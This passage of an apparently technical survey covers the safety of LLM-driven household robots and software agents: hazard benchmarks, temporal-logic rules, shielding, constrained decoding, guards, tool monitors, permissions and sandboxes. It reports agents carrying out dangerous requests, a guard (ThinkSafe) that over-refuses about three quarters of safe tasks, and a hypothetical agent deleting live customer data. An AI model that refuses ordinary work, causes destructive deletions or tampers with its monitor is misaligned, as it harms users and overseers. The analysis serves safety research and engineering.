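Not all of these plans would hurt anyone, because CAPSafe counts an open fridge door as a hazard. In 62 percent of the tasks that Gemini-3-pro still ended unsafely with the fullest prompt, the hazard was something it left behind, such as an open door or a running appliance. But that category also includes a stove left on, which Farag and colleagues rate as severe. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still triggered roughly 15 percent of high-severity hazards on average, such as running a microwave with a sponge inside.

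Asking a model to review its plan can also reduce hazards while causing more tasks to fail. For GPT-5-mini, adding the review cut unsafe completions from 26.7 to 12.8 percent, but safe completions fell as well, from 53.1 to 48.1 percent.

### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to avoid them throughout a long plan. Part of this gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of hazards. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8 percent of unsafe actions, and a planner that handled each hazard correctly at that rate would handle all of 12 independent hazards correctly only 36 percent of the time. With the fullest prompt, Qwen3-32B did better than this, avoiding all hazards in 50.8 percent of tasks, possibly because its plans did not encounter every hazard in the scene.

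A gap remains even when individual hazards are counted, which removes this effect. With the fullest prompt, Gemini-3-pro mitigated about 70 percent of the hazards it encountered, compared with the 99.2 percent it recognised in isolation. Across all models, 57 percent of encountered hazards went unmitigated. The comparison between recognition and mitigation is rough because the two tests contain different mixtures of hazards.

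IS-Bench, in contrast, suggests that recognizing hazards is the main problem. It contains 161 household scenarios with 388 risks in a physics simulator. The agent receives camera images and chooses one action at a time, so a hazard can appear partway through, such as when the agent opens a cabinet and finds a dirty plate. About a quarter of the safety conditions must be met before a risky action, and the rest require the agent to deal with a risk afterwards, for instance by turning off the stove.

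Lu and colleagues gave the agents three levels of help: a reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to list the hazards before planning, and the exact safety conditions that the benchmark would check. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely.

| Model | General reminder | List hazards first | Exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
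| Gemini-2.5-pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

GPT-4o completed 47.5 percent of tasks unsafely when given the general reminder, but only 8.8 percent when given the exact conditions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models can mostly plan around hazards they have been told about but often fail to notice them. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1.25 before rounding, which suggests that these models ran on only 80 of the 161 scenarios. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but GPT-4o's drop is much larger than that.

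The CAPSafe and IS-Bench results are consistent, because in both, models do well when something points them to the hazard and worse when they have to look for it while planning. In CAPSafe's recognition test, the model only has to judge whether one given action is dangerous. IS-Bench's exact conditions specify what the agent has to put right.

Hazards are harder to identify from images. When Lu and colleagues drew boxes around the visible objects, the share of hazards that Gemini-2.5-pro identified before planning rose from 47.8 to 65.7 percent. A robot with an object detector could use such boxes in a real kitchen, but it would not have the benchmark's list of safety conditions.

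### Dangerous instructions and hazards in the scene

In the potato example, the request is harmless but there is a spoon in the microwave, so the robot should remove the spoon and carry on. Other requests are dangerous in themselves. One of Yin and colleagues' examples is to heat a mobile phone on a stove burner, which the robot should decline to do. An executability check accepts both requests, because a phone can be placed on a burner just as a pan can.

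*SafeMind* (2025) tests separately for danger that comes from the instruction and danger that comes from the scene. In 1,405 pairs, the picture stays the same while the instruction is dangerous in one version and safe in the other. In another 750 pairs, the instruction stays the same and the picture changes. For example, "turn on the microwave" becomes dangerous when a cat is lying inside. Two further sets test whether the agent puts steps in a safe order and whether it follows a safety requirement stated in the instruction. The four sets contain 5,558 samples in total. GPT-4 judges each response against an expected answer, and no simulator executes the plans.

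The table gives the percentage of responses that violated no safety constraint. All three systems use GPT-4o. ReAct is an agent design that alternates reasoning with actions, and SafeMindAgent is the benchmark's own agent.

| System | Dangerous instruction | Hazard in the scene | Order of steps | Stated requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 10.3 | 19.1 | 61.1 | 89.7 |
| ReAct | 29.8 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 82.0 |
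| SafeMindAgent | 58.1 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

As in IS-Bench, GPT-4o did best when the instruction spelled out the requirement. SafeMindAgent looks up relevant safety knowledge and checks the task, the plan and the individual actions, but it still got more than 40 percent of the dangerous instructions wrong. Its knowledge came from 300 of the benchmark's tasks, so although the test excluded them, the agent might do worse on unfamiliar hazards.

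An agent can also avoid a hazard in the scene without completing its task. SafeMindAgent avoided 72.8 percent of these hazards, but it both avoided the hazard and completed the task in only 59.8 percent of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the agent probably refused requests that it could have carried out safely.

Yin and colleagues tested nine GPT-4 agents in the AI2-THOR simulator on 300 dangerous tasks and 300 safe counterparts. The most cautious agent, ReAct, refused 10 percent of the dangerous tasks, and six agents refused fewer than 1 percent. Refusal rates were also low when Gemini-2.5-pro, DeepSeek-V2.5 or smaller open models replaced GPT-4. Changing the model affected how well the agents planned more than how often they avoided danger.

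ReAct refused dangerous tasks more often when they were worded abstractly. Yin and colleagues wrote each of 100 dangerous tasks at four levels of abstraction. The most concrete version of one task asks the robot to pour wine on a lit candle, and the most abstract asks it to create a hazardous situation involving fire. ReAct refused 19 percent of the most concrete versions and 48 percent of the most abstract. Yin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 recognizes the danger more easily when the text names it. A household robot's commands are usually concrete, so a model that relies on words such as "hazardous" will miss many dangerous commands.

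Absolute scores on these benchmarks are hard to compare. *SafeMind* uses still images and a language model as judge, while CAPSafe uses text and a simulator. The models in the three older benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher. Model rankings may also differ from one benchmark to another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). They tested risks such as misuse and malicious instructions hidden in data, not household hazards, so the result is only a general caution here.

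### Better execution of harmful requests

If a request's goal is harmful, a planner that achieves its goals more reliably also does harm more reliably. A decoder that withholds the end marker until the goal is met would guarantee the harm whenever the goal was reachable, unless `Decline()` also counted as a valid ending.

Yin and colleagues use a simple formula to separate skill from caution. Let θ be the probability that an agent succeeds at a safe task, and α the probability that it detects the danger in a hazardous task it has not refused. Then

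P(success on a hazardous task) = θ(1 − α)

If α is 0.2 and better planning raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9, success on hazardous tasks rises from 40 to 72 percent. This assumes that safe and hazardous tasks are equally difficult and that skill and caution are independent.

Yin and colleagues applied the formula to the nine agents and found that outright refusals and deliberate failures together accounted for at most about a quarter of hazardous tasks. Poor planning was a more common reason for failure. Stronger language models planned better but were hardly more cautious, so these results are indirect evidence that better execution would make hazardous requests succeed more often.

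Executable steps do not always lead to harm. On hazardous tasks, the agent PCA-EVAL produced executable steps 85 percent of the time but reached only 36 percent of the dangerous goals, because it kept repeating pointless actions. Lota-Bench had a similar share of executable steps, 89 percent, and reached 60 percent of the goals.

The hazards in CAPSafe's tasks come from the scene rather than from dangerous requests, but the results show a related pattern. With the plainest prompt, Mistral-7B completed 21.4 percent of tasks in total and 10.7 percent unsafely, while GPT-4.1 completed 72.4 percent and 56.0 percent unsafely. The pattern did not continue with Gemini-3-pro, which completed 93.4 percent of tasks, 21 points more than GPT-4.1, with nearly all of the additional completions safe. A planner can therefore complete more tasks without causing more hazards if its awareness of hazards also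 improves.

None of these experiments compared harm with and without an executability mask. We can plausibly infer that such a mask would make dangerous requests succeed more often, because it repairs impossible steps regardless of the plan's purpose.

### When the environment prevents the hazard

Whether a hazardous plan is executable depends on the environment, which engineers can change. In the kitchen model, for example, `Toggle_on(Microwave)` requires the door to be closed. This matches real microwave ovens, whose interlock switches cut the power when the door opens. No executable plan in this kitchen runs the microwave with its door open, so for that one hazard, executability implies safety whichever planner the robot uses.

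A manufacturer could extend this protection to the spoon by adding a sensor that prevents the microwave from starting with metal inside. `Toggle_on` would then have an extra precondition, and the spoon plan would no longer be executable. This is consistent with the proof, in which a restriction is sufficient when every plan it permits is safe. In an environment where no possible action could cause harm, every plan that passed an executability check would be safe, but the check would be redundant because an unchecked planner couldn't cause harm either.

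Interlocks also have an advantage over checks that run on a computer, because a door switch does not have to wait for a language model. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) include physical fail-safes among the defences that work while a robot is operating. They warn that a safety check that takes time to compute can come too late when milliseconds matter.

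However, each interlock prevents only the hazards its designer had in mind. A metal sensor would not stop the robot from microwaving a cat, a sponge, or an egg, which could explode. The sensor would also block some safe uses, such as heating food on a metal rack made for that oven.

Automatic shut-offs could deal with some of the hazards CAPSafe lists, such as stoves, taps and toasters left on. It is much harder to design an interlock against putting a knife on a chair, serving expired milk or placing food on a dirty plate, because the robot needs the same movements for useful work, such as putting a fork on a table.

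Interlocks can also fail. If the microwave's door switch sticks, the oven can run with its door open. The transition model still requires a closed door, so the decoder continues to mask `Toggle_on(Microwave)` as long as the robot's state records the door as open. Here the executability check does prevent a hazard, because a rule written to describe how the microwave works also happens to describe how to use it safely.

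## Enforcing written safety rules on each action

A door interlock enforces a safety rule in hardware. Software can enforce similar rules if someone writes them precisely and a program checks each action before the robot carries it out. Unlike an interlock, the program can cover hazards that depend on what happened several actions earlier.

### Writing rules about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators for time. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, here the sequence of states the kitchen passes through.

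| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and in every later state |
| F p | p holds now or in some later state |
| X p | p holds in the next state |
| p U q | q holds at some point, and p holds until then |
| p W q | p holds until q does, or forever if q never holds |

The spoon rule, "never heat while metal is inside", becomes

G ¬(on ∧ metal_inside)

where `on` means that the microwave is running. This is an invariant, a rule that forbids certain states whatever came before them. It blocks the spoon plan at `Toggle_on(Microwave)`. In the kitchen model nobody can put metal into a running microwave, because the door is closed, so the state-dependent decoder could enforce this rule as one more precondition of `Toggle_on`.

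An ordering rule depends on history. "The microwave stays off until the robot has looked inside" becomes

¬on W checked

The state of the kitchen doesn't show whether the robot has looked inside, so the program has to remember it. If the rule used U instead of W, the robot would have to look inside eventually, and a robot that output `Decline()` would break the rule. Neither version covers a spoon that somebody puts in after the robot has looked.

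Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call a formula a safety specification if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "Safety" here describes the form of the rule and has nothing to do with harm. The formula G(on → F ¬on), "whenever the microwave is on, it eventually goes off", does not qualify. However long the microwave has been running, it might still go off later, so no program could identify the action that broke the rule. A deadline solves this:

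G(on → (X ¬on ∨ X X ¬on))

Once the microwave is on, it must be off again within two actions.

### Dead ends

Suppose the kitchen has this deadline rule, and the robot needs its only hand to press the microwave's buttons. `Plate_1` is in the microwave, the door is closed, and the hand is empty. A simple checker blocks an action only if the next state breaks the rule.

| Next action | State afterwards | Rule broken? |
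|---|---|---|
| `Toggle_on(Microwave)` | Microwave on, hand empty | No |
| `Pick_up(Plate_2)` | On for one more action, hand full | No |
| `Place(Plate_2, Counter)` | On for two more actions, hand empty | Yes |
| Or waiting instead | On for two more actions, hand full | Yes |

The checker allows the first two actions, and then every option breaks the rule. `Toggle_off(Microwave)` is unavailable because the robot is holding a plate. Stopping also breaks the rule, because the microwave keeps running. The mistake was picking up `Plate_2`, although that action didn't yet break the rule.

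The standard remedy is shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and will therefore try bad actions. A shield blocks any action that might make breaking a safety rule unavoidable. In their example, a car is heading towards a cliff and must never go over the edge. Checking that rule only at the edge is too late, because the car has to start braking long before.

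The calculation starts with N₀, the set of states in which no rule has been broken, and repeatedly removes states that the robot cannot safely leave:

Nₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Nₖ : some action leads from s only to states in Nₖ }

The process stops when a round removes no states. Alshiekh and colleagues call the remaining states the winning region, because they treat the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. In their game the environment moves first in each turn, a detail simplified here. In the kitchen, the first round removes the state where the microwave is on for one more action and the robot's hand is full. The second round removes nothing, because a robot with an empty hand can still press the button. The shield therefore blocks `Pick_up(Plate_2)` while the microwave is running and still allows `Toggle_off(Microwave)`.

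Every state in the winning region has at least one action that leads only to states in the region, and the shield allows only such actions. By induction, a robot that starts in the region stays there, whatever the learning program selects. This guarantee requires that the model of the environment includes every outcome that can really occur and that the shield receives the true state. The model can be coarse, leaving out details such as the colour of the plates.

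However, a more cautious model can make the shield too restrictive. If the model allows the off button to jam, the robot has no guaranteed way to switch the microwave off. The calculation then rules out every state in which the microwave is running, so the shield never lets the robot heat anything.

A shield can give the learning program a list of allowed actions in advance, which is equivalent to a mask, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Both forms need at least one safe action to be available. Doing nothing is a good default for a robot standing at a counter, but not for a moving car or a robot that has left a stove on.

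### SafeDec: masking a robot's movements

Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, apply constrained decoding to navigation policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug" into small movements. They presented the method at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Each movement is a token, so a decoder can mask it. But the token for "move forward" does not show where the robot will end up, so SafeDec has to predict that before it can apply a rule:

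1. The policy gives every possible movement a score.
2. A simple motion model predicts the robot's position after each movement.
3. A program adds the predicted position to the path so far and checks the result against the rule.
4. The hard variant masks every violating movement. The soft variant only changes the scores.

The rules are written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as distance. Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a robustness ρ, the margin by which a path satisfies the rule. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a stove and its closest approach is 0.8 metres, ρ is 0.3. If its closest approach is 0.3 metres, it breaks the rule and ρ is −0.2.

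The soft variant replaces a movement's score z with

z + β · exp(α · ρ)

where α and β are constants. Suppose the policy considers a violating movement with ρ = −0.2 eight times as probable as a safe one with ρ = 0.3. With α and β both set to 1, the violating movement is still 4.7 times as probable. Raising β to 10 makes the safe one about 25 times as probable, but the robot can still choose the other. (These numbers are invented.)

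Only the hard variant guarantees that the robot's movements satisfy the rule, provided the robot moves as the motion model predicts and its position estimate is exact. Kapoor and colleagues use a unicycle model, a common simplification in which a robot moves along its heading and turns. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of claim as strong but narrow, because it covers only the encoded constraint and the interface through which the robot acts.

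Kapoor and colleagues tested three policies in simulated homes, with 200 runs for each combination of policy, rule and method. The rules were to avoid certain areas, to stay out of one area until reaching another, never to return to an area after leaving it, and to stay inside permitted areas. The filter in the table lets the policy choose any action, then replaces it with a default movement, such as turning on the spot, if it would break the rule. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that kept the rule, then the percentage that completed the task, both averaged here over the three policies.

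| Method | Avoid areas | Keep the order | Never return | Stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 74.8 / 82.3 | 73.0 / 80.7 | 82.7 / 79.8 | 73.0 / 81.3 |
| Filter | 100 / 75.3 | 100 / 68.8 | 100 / 69.7 | 100 / 68.7 |
| SafeDec, hard | 100 / 77.3 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.3 | 100 / 72.2 |
| SafeDec, soft | 87.8 / 80.7 | 91.7 / 77.5 | 95.3 / 77.2 | 87.0 / 76.3 |

The hard variant's task success rate is 5 to 9 points lower, but this overstates the loss because a run that reaches the mug by crossing a forbidden area counts as a completed task. Only 74.8 percent of unconstrained runs avoided the forbidden areas, so at most that many both avoided them and completed the task. The hard variant did both in 77.3 percent of runs. On two of the other rules, the share of its runs that completed the task and followed the rule came within a point of the highest share possible for the unconstrained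 policies.

*STeP* (2026) reports this combined figure directly for robot-arm tasks with added requirements, such as handling fragile objects carefully. Its system monitors STL rules throughout execution and completed 80 percent of tasks without breaking a requirement, compared with 14 and 20 percent for two other systems. It still broke at least one requirement in 20 percent of runs, so monitoring a rule does not by itself guarantee that the system will follow it.

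SafeDec's hard variant checks whether the path has already broken a rule, but not whether every continuation would break one. It has no equivalent of the winning region, so in principle it could reach a dead end. This probably could not happen in these experiments, because the forbidden areas don't move and a robot can avoid entering one by turning on the spot. Turning on the spot would break some other rules, however. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must go to a safe region as soon as it detects some event.

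### When the motion model is wrong

Kapoor and colleagues also added random errors to the robot's motion. At each step, these were about 1 centimetre (5 percent of a normal step forward) and 1 degree (3.3 percent of a normal turn). The researchers describe the resulting drop in rule satisfaction as "relatively small" for all three policies. That is encouraging for a robot in a home, but the proof no longer applied. Enlarging every forbidden area by a few centimetres would cover most of these errors, but not all, because they followed a Gaussian distribution, in which large values are rare but have no upper limit.

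If an error pushes the robot into a forbidden area, its path has permanently broken the invariant. Taken literally, the hard variant's formula then forbids every movement, including the one that leads out, so a working system needs another rule for recovery. The soft variant keeps every movement possible, and Kapoor and colleagues give recovery from an inaccurate motion model as one reason for using it.

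The results are less clear-cut than in the table on SafetyChores, a benchmark with its own score for safety violations. Kapoor and colleagues wrote STL rules for the benchmark's fragile and dangerous objects. Adding the hard variant to SafeVLA, a policy whose training already penalises unsafe behaviour, cut its violation score from 0.205 to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5 to 82.0 percent. For Flare, one of the three policies in the main experiment, the violation score fell only from 0.192 to 0.115. The remaining violations probably come from mismatches between the STL rules and what the benchmark counts, or from movements that the motion model predicted badly.

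### Temporal rules for a software agent

The same kind of rule can restrict an agent that works only in software. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) describes Autogrammar, an Amazon Web Services agent that writes grammars for query languages. Other models can then use these grammars in constrained decoding. At each step, a language model picks a tool, for example to propose a grammar, test a grammar or add training examples. If the choice would break an LTL rule, the program rejects it and asks the model again.

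One rule stops the agent from wasting time on repeated tests. Slightly simplified, it is

G(eval(x) → X(¬eval(x) W data_changed))

After testing a grammar, the agent may not test it again until the training examples have changed. Another rule says that once a time limit has passed, the agent's next action must be to return a grammar. The agent can still finish late without breaking this rule. For example, if a test starts a minute before the limit and takes an hour, the agent finishes about an hour late. If the agent has not proposed any grammar when the limit passes, it is stuck, because it has nothing to return and asking the model again cannot help.

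On Amazon's own log query language, the agent took an average of 461 minutes without these efficiency rules. With them, it was limited to 120 minutes, a 3.8-fold reduction. Precision fell only slightly, from 99.9 to 98.9 percent, but recall fell from 55.5 to 17.6 percent. Judging by the figures, precision here is the share of rejected queries that were invalid, and recall is the share of invalid queries that the grammar rejected. The faster agent's grammar therefore blocked very few valid queries but let most of the invalid ones through.

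Most of these rules concern efficiency, so the experiment shows that a program can make an agent follow temporal rules but provides little evidence about preventing harm. Cheang and colleagues also guarantee that the agent never trains on test data, but they do so by denying its tools access to that data rather than by using temporal logic.

### Who writes the rules

Roboticists write SafeDec's rules in terms of measurable positions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can be hard to design. Cheang and colleagues wrote some of their rules after watching early versions of the agent repeat itself. Most people who own a household robot could not write rules in either of these ways, but they could say "don't run the microwave with metal in it". A language model would then have to turn that sentence into a formula.

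*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025; a different Huang from the one behind Inner Monologue) tested how well models handle such sentences. Its benchmark, CoPE, adds one sentence to each of 100 block-stacking problems and 100 problems about finding a coin in a house. A typical sentence is "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The model either writes the plan itself or translates the whole problem into a formal language for a solver, much as LLM+P does. The languages included PDDL, LTL and a version of PDDL with special syntax for constraints.

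The added sentence often halved the share of correct plans, in both planning and translation. Even Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, lost about 30 percent. The special syntax for constraints added to the losses, because models made more syntax errors in it than in plain PDDL. When Huang, Mohan and colleagues replaced the names of blocks and actions with nonsense words, translation kept most of its accuracy without the added sentence but lost at least two thirds of it with the sentence.

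Few of these sentences are about hazards, and some of the loss comes from harder problems rather than worse understanding. Newer models may also do better. For safety rules, the kinds of error matter more than the exact percentages. Once the models could use error messages to correct their code, most remaining mistakes were in meaning, such as a missing predicate or a wrongly encoded constraint. A solver or checker runs code with these mistakes without reporting an error.

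A faulty translation can also pass testing. CoPE checks the finished plan, which can comply with a constraint by luck even if the translation omits it. Huang, Mohan and colleagues found no such case in 20 samples and call the rate negligible, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 percent. A translation that passes by luck in one kitchen may fail in another.

### Three ways to follow the rules and still cause harm

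A rule checker can record full compliance in each of these accidents:

| Error | What the robot does | Why the checker allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Microwaves an egg in its shell, which bursts | The rules cover metal but not eggs |
| Mistranslated rule | Microwaves a fork | The user said "metal", but the formula says `spoon_inside` |
| Wrong believed state | Microwaves a spoon hidden under a plate | The formula is right, but the software has recorded `metal_inside` as false |

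Comparing the formula with the user's sentence can reveal the fork error but not the missing egg rule, because the sentence doesn't mention eggs either. Finding missing rules takes accident reports, hazard reviews or someone who knows the relevant hazards. An engineer can find mistranslations by running the formula on short traces with known answers. For the spoon rule, these should include a fork in the microwave, an empty microwave and a declined task. The declined task would expose the mistake of writing U instead of W in the ordering rule.

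No change to the formula's wording helps if the camera has missed the spoon and the software treats "not seen" as "not there". The rule can, however, require positive evidence:

G(on → seen_clear)

Here `seen_clear` becomes true when the robot has seen the whole interior without finding metal, and false whenever the door opens again, so the rule also covers the spoon that somebody adds after the robot's first look. But the rule would never let a robot use the microwave if its camera cannot see the back, and would still let a robot use it after mistaking a metal spoon for plastic.

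Errors can also make rules too strict. Meta-Ctrl rejected workable benchmark plans because of its rule that buckets have no lids. In the kitchen, a translation of "metal" that included the microwave's metal walls would block every attempt to heat food. Somebody would notice that error on the first day, but might not notice the fork error until the microwave sparked.

### Missed hazards and needless blocking

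In *RoboSafe* (2025), a vision-language model, Gemini-2.5-flash, monitors a household agent built on GPT-4o and writes most of the agent's safety rules. It writes them as short Python conditions, which an ordinary interpreter checks before each action. If a condition detects a hazard in the current scene, such as a fork in the microwave, the system blocks the action.

For hazards that develop over several actions, the model in *RoboSafe* derives three kinds of rule from the instruction. A prerequisite must come before a risky action, such as taking the fork out before switching on the microwave. An obligation, such as turning off the stove, must follow within a set number of steps. An adjacent action must follow immediately. When the agent is about to break a rule, the system inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. If the stove is already on, this is better than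 stopping. But an obligation that comes due when the robot's hand is full leads to the same dead end as before, and the paper doesn't describe how to calculate which states to avoid.

The interpreter applies each condition exactly, but nothing proves that the condition is right. The system saves a condition for later use if it runs without errors, even though it may not describe the hazard correctly.

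The tests used tasks from SafeAgentBench, and the table averages the results across three agent designs. ThinkSafe is the language-model check that Yin and colleagues had tried on their own benchmark. AgentSpec enforces handwritten rules.

| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
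| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe prevents nearly as many dangerous tasks as RoboSafe but also blocks about three quarters of the safe tasks that the agents could otherwise complete. AgentSpec blocks few safe tasks but misses many dangerous ones. A longer list of rules would have caught more, so this result reflects the particular rules tested more than handwritten rules in general.

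Whether a guard is worth having depends on how common dangerous requests are. Let h be their share of all requests, and suppose that carrying out one of them is k times as bad as failing at one safe task. If a guard prevents a fraction D of dangerous tasks and costs a fraction B of safe ones, it does more good than harm when

k · h · D > (1 − h) · B

For RoboSafe, D is 0.79 and B is 0.07. With k equal to 1, RoboSafe is worth using if more than about 8 percent of requests are dangerous, while for ThinkSafe the threshold is almost half. With k equal to 100, which seems more realistic for a kitchen fire, the thresholds fall to about 1 request in 1,100 for RoboSafe and 1 in 107 for ThinkSafe. The benchmark doesn't show this difference because it has equal numbers of safe and dangerous tasks, whereas a real household probably asks for far more safe ones. The formula also leaves out how people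 react. An owner whose robot refuses three quarters of ordinary requests will probably switch the guard off, which reduces D to zero.

RoboSafe's own results may overstate its performance, because it started with eight examples from the same benchmark and many of the dangerous instructions describe the hazard outright, such as "Put fork into microwave and turn it on". The planning results on CAPSafe suggest that hazards already present in the scene are harder to handle. On the long tasks, RoboSafe more than tripled the share of safe plans, but more than 60 percent of the plans still violated at least one timing requirement.

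## Software agents: tool permissions, sandboxes and real failures

Like the kitchen robot, an agent that manages files or servers can issue a well-formed command that destroys something valuable. But engineers have more places to intervene in software, because every action passes through programs they can change.

### What each control guarantees

Suppose a model proposes the tool call `delete_folder("/data/test")`. A schema fixes the form of the call. A monitor, a program between the model and its tools, decides whether the call runs. Permissions determine what the agent's account can read or change, and a sandbox limits how far the effects can spread.

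| Control | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Schema with an exact mask | Every finished call has the right form | The tool reads the same schema |
| Monitor | No call runs unless the policy allows it | Every call goes through the monitor, and the agent can't alter it |
| Permissions | The agent can't touch anything outside them | The operating system or service enforces them, and the agent has no other credentials |
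| Sandbox | Effects stay inside the boundary | The boundary is where the engineer thinks it is, and the isolating software has no exploitable flaw |

*Causality Laundering* (2026) sets out three classical requirements for a monitor. Every call must pass through it, the agent must not be able to tamper with it, and people must be able to verify how it behaves. The paper's monitor, ARM, runs as a separate process on the only route between the model and its tools.

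In *The control layer for AI*, Louf points out that a sandbox limits where an agent acts, but not which valid-looking actions it attempts there. Louf's company, .txt, sells constrained decoding and proposes compiling permissions into the mask, so that a model could only write a refund between 0 and 500 dollars. This would work for limits that a grammar can express, but a wrong amount within the range would still pass, as with the meeting booked for 180 minutes. The mask also covers only text from that decoder, whereas a limit in the payment service would cover every caller.

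### Deleting the wrong folder

A company asks an agent to free disk space by deleting old test data. The test data is in `/data/test` and the customers' live data is in `/data/live`. The `delete_folder` tool takes one argument, a string called `path`. The monitor allows the tool, the agent's account can delete anything under `/data`, and the sandbox contains that directory.

Suppose the model writes `delete_folder("/data/live")`. The call has the right form, the policy allows it, the account has permission, and the effects stay inside the sandbox. All four guarantees hold, but the call still deletes the customers' data.

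The same loss can occur when the model writes the right path, if an engineer has mistakenly mounted the live disk at `/data/test`. The command then matches the request exactly, but the believed state maps that path to the wrong disk.

| Added control | Model writes `/data/live` | `/data/test` leads to the live disk |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted paths, containing only `/data/test` | Prevents the deletion | Has no effect |
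| Read-only access to the live disk | Prevents the deletion | Prevents it if the restriction applies to the disk itself, not to a path |
| Dry run that lists the affected files | Prevents it if someone checks the list | Prevents it if someone checks the list |
| Backup | Allows the deletion but makes it reversible | Allows the deletion but makes it reversible |
| Human approval of the command | Prevents it if the person notices the path | Probably doesn't help, because the command looks right |

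The list of permitted paths is the only one of these controls that a decoder could enforce by itself. It doesn't help if the agent sometimes has to delete live files too, because the list must then contain both paths and the model chooses between them.

Read-only access blocks deletions whatever the model chooses, but it also blocks legitimate ones. A dry run shows effects that aren't visible in the command, such as the deletion of 40,000 customer records, so a person who reviews its output before approving has much more information than one who sees only the command. A dry run helps less if the agent checks its own output, or if the files change before the real run.

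A backup is useful only if the agent's account can't delete it and somebody has tested that it can be restored. Even then, restoring it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

### Free-text fields

The path in this example is a free-text field, so the schema fixes its type but not its content. A tool with a text field called `query` can accept a database command that deletes every customer record, even when its schema is perfectly enforced. A messaging tool may limit recipients to a fixed list but leave the message body open, so a valid message can contain a password.

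An engineer can replace the general tool `run_query(query)` with a narrow one such as `get_order(order_id)`. The agent can no longer delete anything through this tool, but it can't answer questions that the engineer didn't foresee. A read-only database account keeps the general tool and prevents deletion whatever the query contains, but it doesn't prevent the agent from reading confidential data and putting it in a message.

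*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) addresses this last case, in which a call is syntactically valid but sends data where it should not go. Its monitor checks the finished arguments before the tool runs. It takes the destination and the origin of each protected item from trusted records, so a label the model writes cannot change the monitor's decision.

Rules of this kind are easier to write when the tools have typed arguments. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a policy that forbids the agent to upload a copy of a sensitive file unless it has since rewritten the copy. A monitor can track each file if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing, but a general shell tool gives it only command strings, so it has to approximate the rule. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a parser that splits a shell command into its parts so that a permission handler can decide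 whether to allow it.

### NVIDIA's command grammar

Bash, a command shell, is a hard case for constrained decoding because a single line can read files, change them and open network connections. NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (May 2026) reports tests by the company's AI Red Team, a security research group. The team's program turns each command's help text into a grammar. The grammar for `grep`, which searches files, allows up to eight options, then a search word of up to 200 characters and up to five paths. The search word may contain almost anything except spaces and some shell operators.

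NVIDIA states that the grammar "isn't intended to prove that every accepted command is safe". A grammar built this way for a deletion command would not restrict the path, so it would accept both folders in the earlier example.

The team gave 299 tasks to 13 small models. A parser checked the syntax of each command a model wrote under the grammar. If the command didn't parse, the model tried again without the grammar, with the error message in its context. The average pass rate rose from 62.5 to 75.2 percent, and the rate for the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 16.7 to 59.2 percent.

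| Type of task | Tasks | Model alone | Grammar and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic input and output | 57 | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Filtering and transforming text | 65 | 55.1% | 72.5% |
| Gathering information and acting on it | 139 | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| Shell constructs, such as loops and chained commands | 38 | 69.4% | 69.0% |

Across all models and tasks, the combination fixed 676 failures (46 percent) and broke 181 commands that had worked (7 percent). NVIDIA attributes the broken commands to incomplete grammars and to tasks with several solutions, where the grammar conflicted with the one the model favoured. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grammar and how much from the second attempt.

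NVIDIA suggests adding safety rules to the grammar, such as requiring a timeout or forbidding destructive options. But the grammar doesn't constrain commands written on the second attempt, so a rule encoded only in the grammar would not apply to them. An engineer who wants the rule to hold for every command has to check each command against it before execution.

One task is to delete the files named in a list. SmolLM2-360M tended to stop halfway through the command, and the grammar steered it towards the part that passes the file names on for deletion. This improves reliability, but if the list named the wrong files, the grammar would also make their deletion more likely.

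NVIDIA recommends measuring syntax and task success separately and running commands in a sandbox. In another NVIDIA design, the user confirms every command before it runs.

### Progent: permissions that can only shrink without approval

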